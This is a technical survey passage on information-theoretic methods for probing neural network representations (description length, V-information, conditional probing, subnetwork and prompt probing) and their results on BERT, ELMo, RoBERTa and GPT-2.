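The two codes mostly agree, which Voita and Titov take as a sign of reliability. But the codes disagree on coreference, where the variational code is longer for the trained layer 2 (56.8 kbits) than for the random one (54.3), while the online code is shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65). The codes also disagree about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for recognising named entities and for classifying relations between nouns, although these differences are small.

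### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's complexity and its errors into one number, whereas *Pareto Probing* keeps complexity and accuracy separate. The experimenter trains many probes on the same representation and plots each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier, and the area under it (the hypervolume) summarises how accurately probes can predict the property from the representation across all levels of complexity.

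The paper measures complexity in four ways. Two apply only to linear probes and use the singular values of the weight matrix W, which show how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The other two apply to any probe and measure how well it can fit noise. For one, the experimenter shuffles the labels among all the words and records the probe's accuracy on its training data. For the other, the experimenter also shuffles the words, so that the structure of real sentences can't help the probe memorise. Control tasks, by contrast, give each word type a single label and measure accuracy on the test set.

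If researchers cared only about simplicity, the best representation for tagging would give each word its own vector and ignore context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either these vectors or fastText's beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The comparison may favor the one-vector-per-word representation, because the probe learns those vectors during training and the nuclear norm apparently counts only W.

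*Pareto Probing* argues that the usual tasks are too easy. A lookup table gets 86% of English part-of-speech tags right, and 68% of dependency labels when given the two words each edge connects. The paper therefore recommends full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's head. The accompanying table gives hypervolumes for this task, using shuffled labels to measure complexity.

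| Language | Random vector for each word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads in every language except Marathi, which has by far the smallest treebank. In English, fastText is hardly better than random vectors, so the gain there comes mainly from context.

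The complexity measure can change the ranking. On Finnish parts of speech, fastText's hypervolume is larger than BERT's under the nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86) but smaller under rank (0.78 against 0.80). *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that measuring a probe's complexity is an open problem and advises publishing the whole curve along with the hypervolume.

It objects to description length on related grounds, because an experimenter can choose a prior that makes a favoured kind of probe look simple. This objection applies to the variational code. The online code has no prior over weights, but the probe's design and training procedure have a similar effect because they determine which patterns the probe learns quickly.

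### The number of labels matters

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on n, the number of labels the experimenter has. They plot a probe's loss, its cross-entropy on new data, against the number of training examples. The online code length is the area under this curve from zero to n, so changing n can change which of two representations ranks higher.

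They illustrate this with a label that says whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string of d bits is odd or even. One representation is the correct label with occasional random errors, and the other is the raw string. Suppose d is 1,000 and 10% of the noisy labels are wrong. The noisy label leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example, however much data there is. With the raw string, a probe can't predict the label at first, but after about 1,000 examples a probe that can solve linear equations can identify the hidden positions, and later labels add nothing to the code length. For 1,000 labels, the code lengths are about 470 bits with the noisy label and 1,000 with the raw string. Beyond roughly 2,130 labels, the raw string has the shorter code.

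The same thing happens with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues ran Voita and Titov's code on part-of-speech data of different sizes. Their figures are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online code, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Online code, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length, tolerance 0.1 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
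| Examples needed, tolerance 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The context-free layer has the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest, by a wide margin, with 474,838. This fits Kunz and Kuhlmann's finding that probes trained on little data do better on context-free vectors.

The last two rows are the measures that Whitney and colleagues propose instead. The experimenter first decides what loss ε would count as solving the task. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above that tolerance:

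SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, and the sum runs over an unlimited number of examples. Once the loss reaches ε, further examples add nothing to the sum, assuming that more data never makes the probe worse. The ordinary online code, by contrast, keeps growing as long as any uncertainty remains. The other measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of examples that brings the loss to ε.

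In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, suppose the tolerance ε is 0.2 bits. The real property has a surplus of 100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.3 = 170 bits, and 400 examples are enough to reach the tolerance. The probe for the random labels hasn't reached it after all 1,000, so the experimenter can report only that their surplus is at least 80 + 300 × 0.75 + 600 × 0.6 = 665 bits. Whitney and colleagues see reporting only a lower bound as an advantage, because accuracy and description length always produce a ranking, even when there is too little data to justify one.

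The tolerance is also a choice, and it too can reverse the ranking. If ε were 0.75 nats, ELMo's layers 0 and 1 would both reach it at about 461 examples, but layer 0 would have the smaller surplus, about 539 nats compared with 664 for layer 1. Still, a tolerance is easier to defend than a dataset size, because the experimenter chooses it based on how good a predictor they want, whereas the dataset size usually depends on how much text someone had time to annotate.

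### Which probes?

Whitney and colleagues concede that their measures, like the older ones, depend on the probe and how the experimenter trains it. Voita and Titov's ten settings don't remove this worry, since all ten used similar MLPs.

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) uses several probes in the online code, all learning from the same stream of labels. For each new label, the code combines the probes' predictions, giving more weight to probes that have been predicting well and allowing for the possibility that the best probe has just changed.

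Suppose a linear probe in the 1,000-label example needs 0.4 bits per label in the second block and 0.3 in the third. Its total is 100 + 120 + 180 = 400 bits, more than the original probe's 370. An ideal switching code would use the linear probe for the second block and the original for the third, for a total of 340 bits plus a few more for the switch. Li and colleagues found that a plain mixture, which assumes that one probe is best throughout, gave much longer codes than switching, because simple probes tend to do best early and flexible ones later.

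They tested the method on image networks and found that rankings by accuracy changed from one probe to another. Switching gives a single score for the whole set of probes and also shows which probe suits the representation at each dataset size. The experimenter still has to choose the set, but including a poor probe does little harm to the score. V-information instead handles the dependence on the choice of probe by making the family of probes part of the definition.

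### The online code in recent work

Recent work mostly uses the online code. It is easy to apply because it works with an ordinary probe and training procedure, whereas the variational code needs a different loss and a probe whose weights are distributions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the online code can use any method of updating the model that depends only on earlier data, so it suits networks trained by gradient descent.

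The online code also tends to be shorter. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* because variational codes depend heavily on the prior and often give loose bounds. They cite 2018 experiments by Blier and Ollivier in which the variational code compressed image labels poorly. But Voita and Titov's variational codes were slightly shorter than their online ones on the control-task data, so the problem may be limited to particular variational methods.

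Sun and colleagues applied the online code to explanations instead of activations. They gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. A model could answer from the passage or from memory. Highlighting methods score how much each word of the passage influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues trained a small MLP to predict from the top five scores which source the model had used. They averaged the code length over ten random orderings of the data because it depends on the order.

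They also estimated mutual information, but considered it prone to overfitting because it doesn't account for complexity. By that estimate, scores from deleting one word at a time removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source in typical cases, while two widely used methods based on gradients and attention removed about 9%. The code lengths showed a similar pattern, so the choice of measure made little difference here.

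Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapted surplus description length to fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on a particular task. Surplus description length needs a tolerance or the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. They subtract the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

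EDL = L(online) − n × (final test loss)

If the final model in the 1,000-label example had a test loss of 0.15 bits, the excess would be 370 − (1,000 × 0.15) = 220 bits. If the labels were instead random for every example, nothing learned from one would help with another, so the online code would take about 1,000 bits, the test loss would stay at 1 bit, and the excess would be about zero. Voita and Titov's measure of the probe would still be large in this case if the final probe had memorised its training labels, because it includes everything the probe had to store. Donoway and colleagues count only what helps with new examples.

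## What can a limited reader extract that a baseline does not already give?

Suppose someone encrypts a document with RSA, a standard method, using a public key. A reader with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible text with the same key until one matched, so the encrypted document has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. Someone with an ordinary computer and no private key, however, could not learn the topic from it. Mutual information is defined for a reader with unlimited computing power, which is also why BERT's vectors turned out to contain exactly as much information as the sentence.

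*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) redefined information to account for a reader's computational limits. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applied this definition to probes. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that searching for syntax in BERT's vectors makes no sense, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

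### Information for a limited reader

Let V be the set of functions that a reader may use to turn a representation into probabilities, such as all linear probes. V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any function in V can reach:

H_V(z | h) = min over g in V of E[−log₂ g(z | h)]

H_V(z) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see h and has to give the same probabilities every time. V-information is the difference:

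I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every function, it contains the one that gives the true probability of each tag for each representation. No function has a lower cross-entropy, so V-entropy becomes Shannon's entropy and V-information becomes mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that V let the reader ignore h, which a probe can do by setting its weights to zero. Seeing h therefore can't raise the V-entropy, so V-information is never negative.

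An ordinary softmax probe can reproduce the tag frequencies using only its bias terms, so H_V(z) equals H(z). V-information is then H(z) minus the best probe's cross-entropy. Pimentel and colleagues interpreted this same quantity as a lower bound on mutual information. If a linear probe extracts less than an MLP, its score underestimates the mutual information but may exactly measure what a linear reader can extract.

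In the earlier example, a word is a noun when two activations differ. Suppose it is a verb when they match. If each activation is 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, the mutual information between the activations and the tag is 1 bit, but the V-information for linear probes is zero. Now suppose the network's next layer computes a new activation that is 1 when the first two differ. A linear probe can read the tag directly from this activation, so the V-information rises to 1 bit.

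This violates the data processing inequality, which assumes a reader who can compute any function of h. A linear reader can't compute the function needed here, so the network makes the information usable for that reader, as decryption does for someone without the key. For a family of MLPs with a few hidden units, the V-information would have been 1 bit both before and after. The definition thus quantifies Alain and Bengio's idea that layers make information readable by a simple classifier.

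V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors of hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for more flexible families.

### When the baseline knows something else

Studies such as Zhang and Bowman's compare a probe on the representation with a separate probe on a baseline. Subtracting one probe's score from the other's works badly if the two inputs contain different information about the property.

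Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common in a text, and 90% of its words always have the same tag. The other 10% are words like *record*, which have their usual tag three quarters of the time and the other tag the rest of the time. Half of these ambiguous words are usually nouns and half are usually verbs. The baseline identifies the word. The representation contains the tag only when an ambiguous word has its unusual tag, and is blank otherwise.

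| Input to the probe | Bits left per word |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Baseline | 0.08 |
| Representation | 0.975 |
| Both | 0.00 |

The representation contains all the information about the tags that the word alone does not provide. Yet subtraction gives it a score of 0.08 − 0.975, or about −0.89 bits, which suggests that it is nearly worthless.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline vector b joined to the representation h, and another on b joined to a vector of zeros. The zeros hold the place of h without providing any information. The difference in cross-entropy estimates the conditional V-information:

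I_V(h → z | b) = H_V(z | b) − H_V(z | b, h)

In the example, this is 0.08 bits. The value does not depend on whether the representation also contains the information that the baseline already provides.

Pimentel and colleagues defined gain as a conditional quantity but estimated it by subtracting the results of separate probes on BERT and fastText. A perfect reader would get the same result either way, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. A real probe on BERT has to learn to recover the word, whereas the fastText probe received a vector that represented it directly. This difference may partly explain why the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in six of the eleven languages. A probe given both vectors could have relied on fastText's alone, so only overfitting or poor training could have made its gain negative.

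### ELMo and RoBERTa, after conditioning

Hewitt and Liang left open whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, or only makes the word easier to recognise. Hewitt and colleagues later returned to this question with linear probes on English text, using the context-free input layer as the baseline. They reported their ELMo results in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditioning, layer 1 | Conditioning, layer 2 |
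|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse tags, conditioning halves the first layer's lead, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of the apparent difference therefore came from information the input layer already provided, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. The first layer is still slightly ahead, which agrees with Voita and Titov's code lengths.

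The remaining lead is small enough for estimation error to matter. With perfectly trained probes, conditioning could never give a lower score than subtraction, because giving a probe b as well as h can't raise the V-entropy. But for sentiment on layer 1, conditioning scored about 0.01 bits lower than subtraction.

The results are clearer for RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its input. These figures are differences between the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report.

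| Property and method | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags, subtraction | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Coarse tags, conditioning | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency labels, subtraction | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| Dependency labels, conditioning | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |

Part-of-speech information declines by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtracting the baseline, but hardly changes when measured by conditioning on it. The later layers make the word's usual tag harder to read but preserve what the context adds. Dependency-label information declines on both measures, though less with conditioning. Conditioning makes little difference for sentiment, where the score peaks at just under 0.2 bits at layer 7 and falls to less than 0.08 by layer 12.

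Kim and colleagues found a similar unevenness in large language models in 2025, according to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026). Usable information can rise, fall and partly recover before the output. *Beyond Surface Statistics* therefore measures how much access to the question reduces uncertainty about the answer at each layer, and adds up the results over a set of layers instead of relying on the last one alone.

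Conditioning on a baseline removes only the information that the baseline provides. Here the baseline was the word's own input vector, so the 0.2 bits may still come from the identities of neighbouring words, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis would predict. Adding the neighbours' vectors to the baseline would test whether they do.

A representation can also have a positive conditional score without predicting the property by itself. For example, if the baseline is an encrypted document and the representation is its key, neither reveals the topic alone. A reader that can run the decryption can recover the topic from the two together, so conditioning on the document attributes all the information about the topic to the key.

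### How much was there to gain?

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a conditional score can mislead when the data change. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, as in a meta-analysis. The networks received each study's result and its sampling variance, a measure of its noise. From the spread of the results, they had to infer the heterogeneity, which is how much the true effect varies between studies. Linear probes then predicted the heterogeneity from the last layer, with the sampling variances as the baseline.

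The scores are R² values, which measure the share of the variation that a probe explains. For linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, V-information equals R² times the variance of the property, so a gain in R² is conditional V-information divided by that variance.

The conditional gain was 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.34 on data where sampling noise dominated. Noisy studies contain less information about heterogeneity, so any reader would gain less from them. Garg estimated the maximum gain on each dataset by giving a linear probe features of the full input. This ceiling was 0.66 on the first dataset and 0.36 on the second, so the representation supplied 97% and 95% of the available gain, respectively.

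The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable than the percentages, because processing can create V-information. A linear probe's score on the input is therefore not an upper limit for a linear probe on a later layer. Because the task was artificial, Garg could also compute the ceiling for a perfect reader, which was 0.76 on the first dataset and 0.40 on the second. The probe recovered 84% and 85% of those ceilings. By either measure, the data had become less informative and the representation had hardly changed.

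A baseline's score also depends on the reader. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict, from the hidden states early in a model's response, whether the answer will be correct. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on surface features scored 0.515, and adding the hidden states raised this by 0.243. A classifier that used word statistics from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response scored 0.641, which cut the hidden states' lead to 0.118. A fine-tuned language model scored higher still with the same text, and the paper concludes that across questions the hidden states do not beat every reader of the visible text. The hidden states retained some signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct.

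### Information after a limited number of examples

V-information describes a reader who has already found the best function in V, however many labelled examples that took. Pimentel and Cotterell instead propose Bayesian mutual information, which describes a reader who has seen a particular dataset d_N of N examples. The reader starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible setting of the probe's weights, and updates it on the examples. The information is then

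I_θ(h → z | d_N) = H_θ(z | d_N) − H_θ(z | h, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies on real labels after N examples, the first for predictions without the representation and the second for predictions with it.

This quantity can be negative. Suppose a reader predicts the second of two independent fair coin tosses, and starts out believing that it matches the first with probability 2/3. Without knowing the first toss, the reader gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, for a surprise of 1 bit. After seeing the first toss, the surprise is 0.585 bits half the time and 1.585 bits the other half, for an average of 1.085 bits. Seeing the first toss therefore provides −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

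V-information would be zero here, because the best function ignores the first toss. The Bayesian reader hasn't yet seen enough tosses to learn to ignore it. V-information can be negative only for individual examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this pointwise version, which is negative when the prediction for an example would have been better without the input.

Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors that make the information zero before any examples arrive. If the prior allows for the true distribution, then under some technical conditions the information approaches the true mutual information as the number of examples, N, grows. If the prior excludes the true distribution, the information approaches V-information, where V is the set of functions that the prior allows.

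The learning curves covered English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with datasets ranging from one example to a whole treebank. The probes had up to two hidden layers. In English, part-of-speech information was easier to extract from ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText. As the datasets grew, random vectors for each word slowly caught up with fastText, most clearly in English, which is what we would expect if both only identify the word.

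When the probes had few examples of English dependency labels, BERT and its relatives gave negative information, while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, since a probe with a weak prior can find accidental patterns in a long vector. The result fits Whitney and colleagues' finding that ELMo's context-free layer has the shortest code when labels are scarce. It also weakens the claim in *Pareto Probing* that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to be useful, because even tagging is hard to learn from a few examples.

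However, the probes were only approximately Bayesian. A fully Bayesian probe averages its predictions over all plausible weight settings. These probes used only the most probable setting, which tends to make predictions overconfident when data are scarce. Some of the negative information may come from this shortcut.

### What each measure holds fixed

Whitney and colleagues plotted a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Description length, Bayesian mutual information and V-information each measure a property of this curve. Description length, when computed with an online code, is the area under the curve. Bayesian mutual information is how far the loss after N examples has fallen below the loss of predictions made without the representation. V-information is the size of that drop as the number of examples grows without limit.

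The earlier example with 1,000 labels in two equally common classes shows the difference. Suppose the probes for the real property and for the arbitrary labels would both eventually reach 0.1 bits per label.

| Measure, in bits | Real property | Arbitrary label for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mutual information, 100 examples | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian mutual information, 400 examples | 0.8 | 0.2 |
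| V-information | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Online code length, 1,000 labels | 370 | 865 |

V-information is the same for both tasks because it ignores how hard each task is to learn. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and regard description length as complementary. Conditioning on a baseline deals with memorisation differently. If the baseline identifies each word and the probe can memorise the arbitrary labels from it, the representation adds nothing, so its conditional score is zero.

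Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure partly because it settles at a finite value as the dataset grows, while description length grows without limit. Dividing description length by the number of labels would fix this, since the average approaches the V-entropy. Pimentel and Cotterell also object that surplus description length grows without limit, but they take the tolerance to be the true entropy. If the tolerance is a loss that the probe can eventually get below, as in Whitney and colleagues' examples, the surplus stops growing.

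### Is the choice of V a hypothesis?

V-information can be computed only after someone chooses V. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. For example, the distance-matching probe that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested is based on the hypothesis that distances in a syntax tree correspond to squared distances between vectors after a linear transformation. Pimentel and Cotterell say that restricting the analysis to linear probes "seems arbitrary", and would rather limit the data. But defining their reader still requires a family of functions and a prior over it, and description length also requires a choice of probe.

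Garg's results for Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, suggest that the choice of labels can work as a hypothesis about how the network represents the board. A linear probe predicts the state of each square. Its baseline input records who placed a disc on the square and when, but not whether later moves flipped the disc to the other colour. With the labels black, white and empty, adding the network's activations to this input lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points. Adding them raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move.

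Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so a perfect reader would find equal information about both. A linear probe can't compute this conversion because it depends on whether two things match, as in the noun and verb example above. The results therefore support a specific claim about the form of the encoding, that the network represents the board linearly relative to the current player. A flexible probe alone would not have shown this, because it can predict the colours fairly well too.

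Other uses offer less guidance on the choice of V, the family of allowed readers. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared layers of image-recognition networks by how well they could map one layer's activations onto another's. Over 12,459 comparisons, similarity was lowest when they allowed only rotations and reflections, higher when they also allowed rescaling, and highest with any linear map plus a constant. This order is guaranteed because each family includes the one before, but some pairs scored as very different under the strictest family and nearly identical under the most flexible one. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of V a "design freedom", which is reasonable for an engineer who knows what will read the representation. The best comparable argument for linear probes is that the network's own next layer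 starts with weighted sums. Without such a reason, it is safer to report results for several families.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* limits the reader's computing time instead of the form of its functions. Among all programs that run within the limit, it selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the reader can learn, and the number of bits measures what still looks random. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for any realistic time limit and looks almost completely random, even though a short seed determines all of it. Nobody can search through all programs, so the practical estimates consider only neural networks. The experimenter therefore still has to choose a family of functions, which brings back some of the arbitrariness that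 a time limit seems to avoid.

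## What happens when the model's own weights are tuned?

The probes discussed so far are trained on a network whose weights stay frozen, whereas fine-tuning changes them. Probing research uses fine-tuning in two different experiments. In the first, the experimenter trains the network together with the probe, so that BERT itself learns to tag parts of speech. The resulting accuracy shows how well BERT can learn to tag. In the second, the experimenter takes a BERT already fine-tuned to classify film reviews, freezes it, and trains an ordinary part-of-speech probe on its activations. The probe's accuracy shows how fine-tuning on reviews affected the part-of-speech information in BERT's activations.

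### Fine-tuning as a probe

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and got 95.7% of the tags right. They then replaced all of BERT's weights with random values, fine-tuned it the same way, and still got 84.4%. The random network contained no information about English, so it must have learned from the tagged sentences.

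Fine-tuning can change all of BERT's weights, so a high score may mean that BERT already represented parts of speech, or only that its pretrained weights were a good starting point for learning them. After fine-tuning, the pretrained network scored 11 points higher than the randomly initialized one, which shows that pretraining helped. But that difference probably understates what BERT had already learned, because the random network learned much of the same thing during fine-tuning.

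### Deleting weights instead of changing them

Cao and colleagues proposed a more restricted method, subnetwork probing. It keeps BERT's weights at their pretrained values and learns only which ones to set to zero. If part of a network computes 2a − 3b, setting weights to zero can turn this into 2a, −3b or 0, but not a + b.

Gradient descent can't choose directly between keeping a weight and deleting it, so the method starts with a soft choice. Each weight φᵢ gets a mask Zᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network uses φᵢZᵢ in place of φᵢ. A trainable number θᵢ controls the mask:

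Sᵢ = σ((log(Uᵢ / (1 − Uᵢ)) + θᵢ) / β)

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2Sᵢ − 0.1))

Uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squashes its input into the same range, and β sets how sharp the choice is. The stretch from Sᵢ to Zᵢ makes the mask exactly 0 whenever Sᵢ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 whenever it is above 11/12. Training raises θᵢ for useful weights and lowers it for the rest, by minimising

task loss + λ × (expected share of masks above zero)

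The penalty λ is zero for the first quarter of training and then rises, so the search optimizes for accuracy first and for deletion later. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which still uses the method, rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at the end.

Several weights can also share one bit of the mask. With one bit for each of 72 large weight matrices in BERT, the mask takes 72 bits. By default, Cao and colleagues used one bit per neuron, or 55,296 bits. Their comparison probe, an MLP with one hidden layer on top of frozen BERT, has about 1.2 million weights at full size, each taking between 1 and 32 bits.

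The table compares both probes with full fine-tuning. "Random layers" means only the input word vectors kept their pretrained values. The parsing score is the percentage of words given the right head and label, averaged across classes. The score for names is F1, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms.

| Task and method | Pretrained | Random layers | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
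| Parts of speech, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Dependency parsing, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| Named entities, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

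The subnetwork probe was clearly less accurate than the MLP on random networks only for named entities with all weights random, although the abstract claims this for random networks in general. On parts of speech, it did slightly better than the MLP on both random networks. The gap between pretrained and random networks is a better argument for the method, because it was larger with subnetworks than with the MLP in all six comparisons. In parsing, the gap between pretrained and fully random BERT was 47 points with subnetworks, 34 with the MLP and 15 with fine-tuning.

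Cao and colleagues also varied the complexity of both probes and plotted accuracy against it, as in *Pareto Probing*. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity. With 72 bits it still did well on tagging and parsing, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits don't include the output layer that both methods also train, which for 17 tags would have about 13,000 weights. The comparison is still fair because both probes have this layer, but an output layer on unmasked BERT is already a linear probe.

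It is less clear that the method finds an "existing" subnetwork, as Cao and colleagues put it. Once some weights are gone, the rest receive inputs they never receive in ordinary BERT. Choosing which weights to delete is also a way of learning, since earlier work that Cao and colleagues cite used masks to teach an image network new tasks. A good subnetwork shows that BERT's weights can do the task after some deletions, which is a claim about the weights, not the representations BERT normally computes.

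### Probing with a prompt

*Probing via Prompting* keeps all of the model's weights fixed and changes the input. To tag *record* in a sentence, the experimenter gives GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word *record* and an end marker, and GPT-2 predicts the tag as the next token. Each tag is a new token with a fixed random vector. The only trained part is a prefix of 200 "virtual tokens", which are vectors that come before the input and needn't match any real words.

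The prefix outperformed a linear probe and an MLP probe on all five tasks in the paper. When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix did barely better than guessing the most common class. The next table gives the accuracies for part-of-speech tagging and its control task.

| | Prompt | MLP | Linear | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags, trained GPT-2 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 89.6 | 12.6 |
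| Real tags, random GPT-2 | 13.1 | 47.9 | 38.8 | 12.6 |
| Control task, trained GPT-2 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 48.8 | 6.6 |
| Control task, random GPT-2 | 7.7 | 45.7 | 35.8 | 6.6 |
| Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | 19.8 | 24.4 | 40.8 | |

The two standard checks give opposite results for the prompt. Of the probes, it appears least able to learn a task by itself when tested on a random network, but most able when tested with a control task.

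*Probing via Prompting* argues that the control task is at fault, because the prompt's control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when the weights were random. The task assumes that arbitrary labels can't be in the representations, so accuracy on them comes from the probe alone. If that were true, the probe should be able to learn the labels from any representations.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the network too, as Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo had shown. But the 74.5% still matters, because the prefix and trained GPT-2 together learned arbitrary labels for thousands of words and could have learned some of the real tags in the same way.

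The random network is also a poor test of the prefix probe. An MLP probe does its own computation on whatever vectors it receives, while a prefix can only work through GPT-2's layers. Randomizing those layers removes both GPT-2's knowledge of grammar and the prefix's means of learning. The paper suggests a similar explanation, citing work that treats prefixes as small modules inside the network, and concedes that the prefix may learn part of the task.

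Both papers also looked at where in the network each property is encoded, and their results conflict. In BERT, the subnetworks for parts of speech were in lower layers than those for named entities. *Probing via Prompting* pruned GPT-2's attention heads, the units that move information between words, while training the prefix. The heads that remained for parts of speech were on average in higher layers than those for any other task. An MLP probe on the same GPT-2 instead placed parts of speech lower than any other task. The paper advises against drawing conclusions about location from a single method.

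### Do probes predict what fine-tuning will use?

If probes identify the layers with useful information, fine-tuning should depend most on those layers. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, 2020) tested this by resetting some of BERT's layers to random weights and then fine-tuning the whole network. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical. For comparison, they trained linear probes for the same tasks on each layer of frozen BERT.

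The probes were close to chance on the first six layers. Yet after fine-tuning, a model that kept only its early layers and had the rest reset did much better than one that had been fully reset. Tamkin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing representations from parameters. A probe tests whether a layer's output already contains the answer in a readable form, while fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights, which may compute something that later layers can learn to use.

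With 5,000 or 50,000 training examples, the early pretrained layers provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the network had enough data to relearn the later ones. With 500 examples, the benefit of each layer followed the probe's accuracy much more closely. Shuffling the order of the pretrained layers removed nearly all the benefit, so their value as starting points depended on their order and not just on each layer individually.

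Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, got a more encouraging result. They asked which of two features a network adopts when both fit most of the training data. These sentences are similar to theirs:

| Sentence | Verb agrees with subject | Noun before verb is singular | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guards of the museum record the visit | yes | yes | grammatical |
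| The guards of the museums records the visit | no | no | ungrammatical |
| The guards of the museum records the visit | no | yes | ungrammatical |

If the real rule about agreement and a shortcut about the nearest noun give the same answer for every training sentence, a network could learn either one. Counterexamples, where the two give different answers, show that the shortcut is wrong. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50% for 20 pairs of a real rule and a shortcut. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned network was almost perfect.

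They used online code length, following Voita and Titov, to measure how easy each feature was to extract, then divided the shortcut's code length by the rule's. The higher this ratio, the fewer counterexamples the network needed to learn the rule. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it even without counterexamples.

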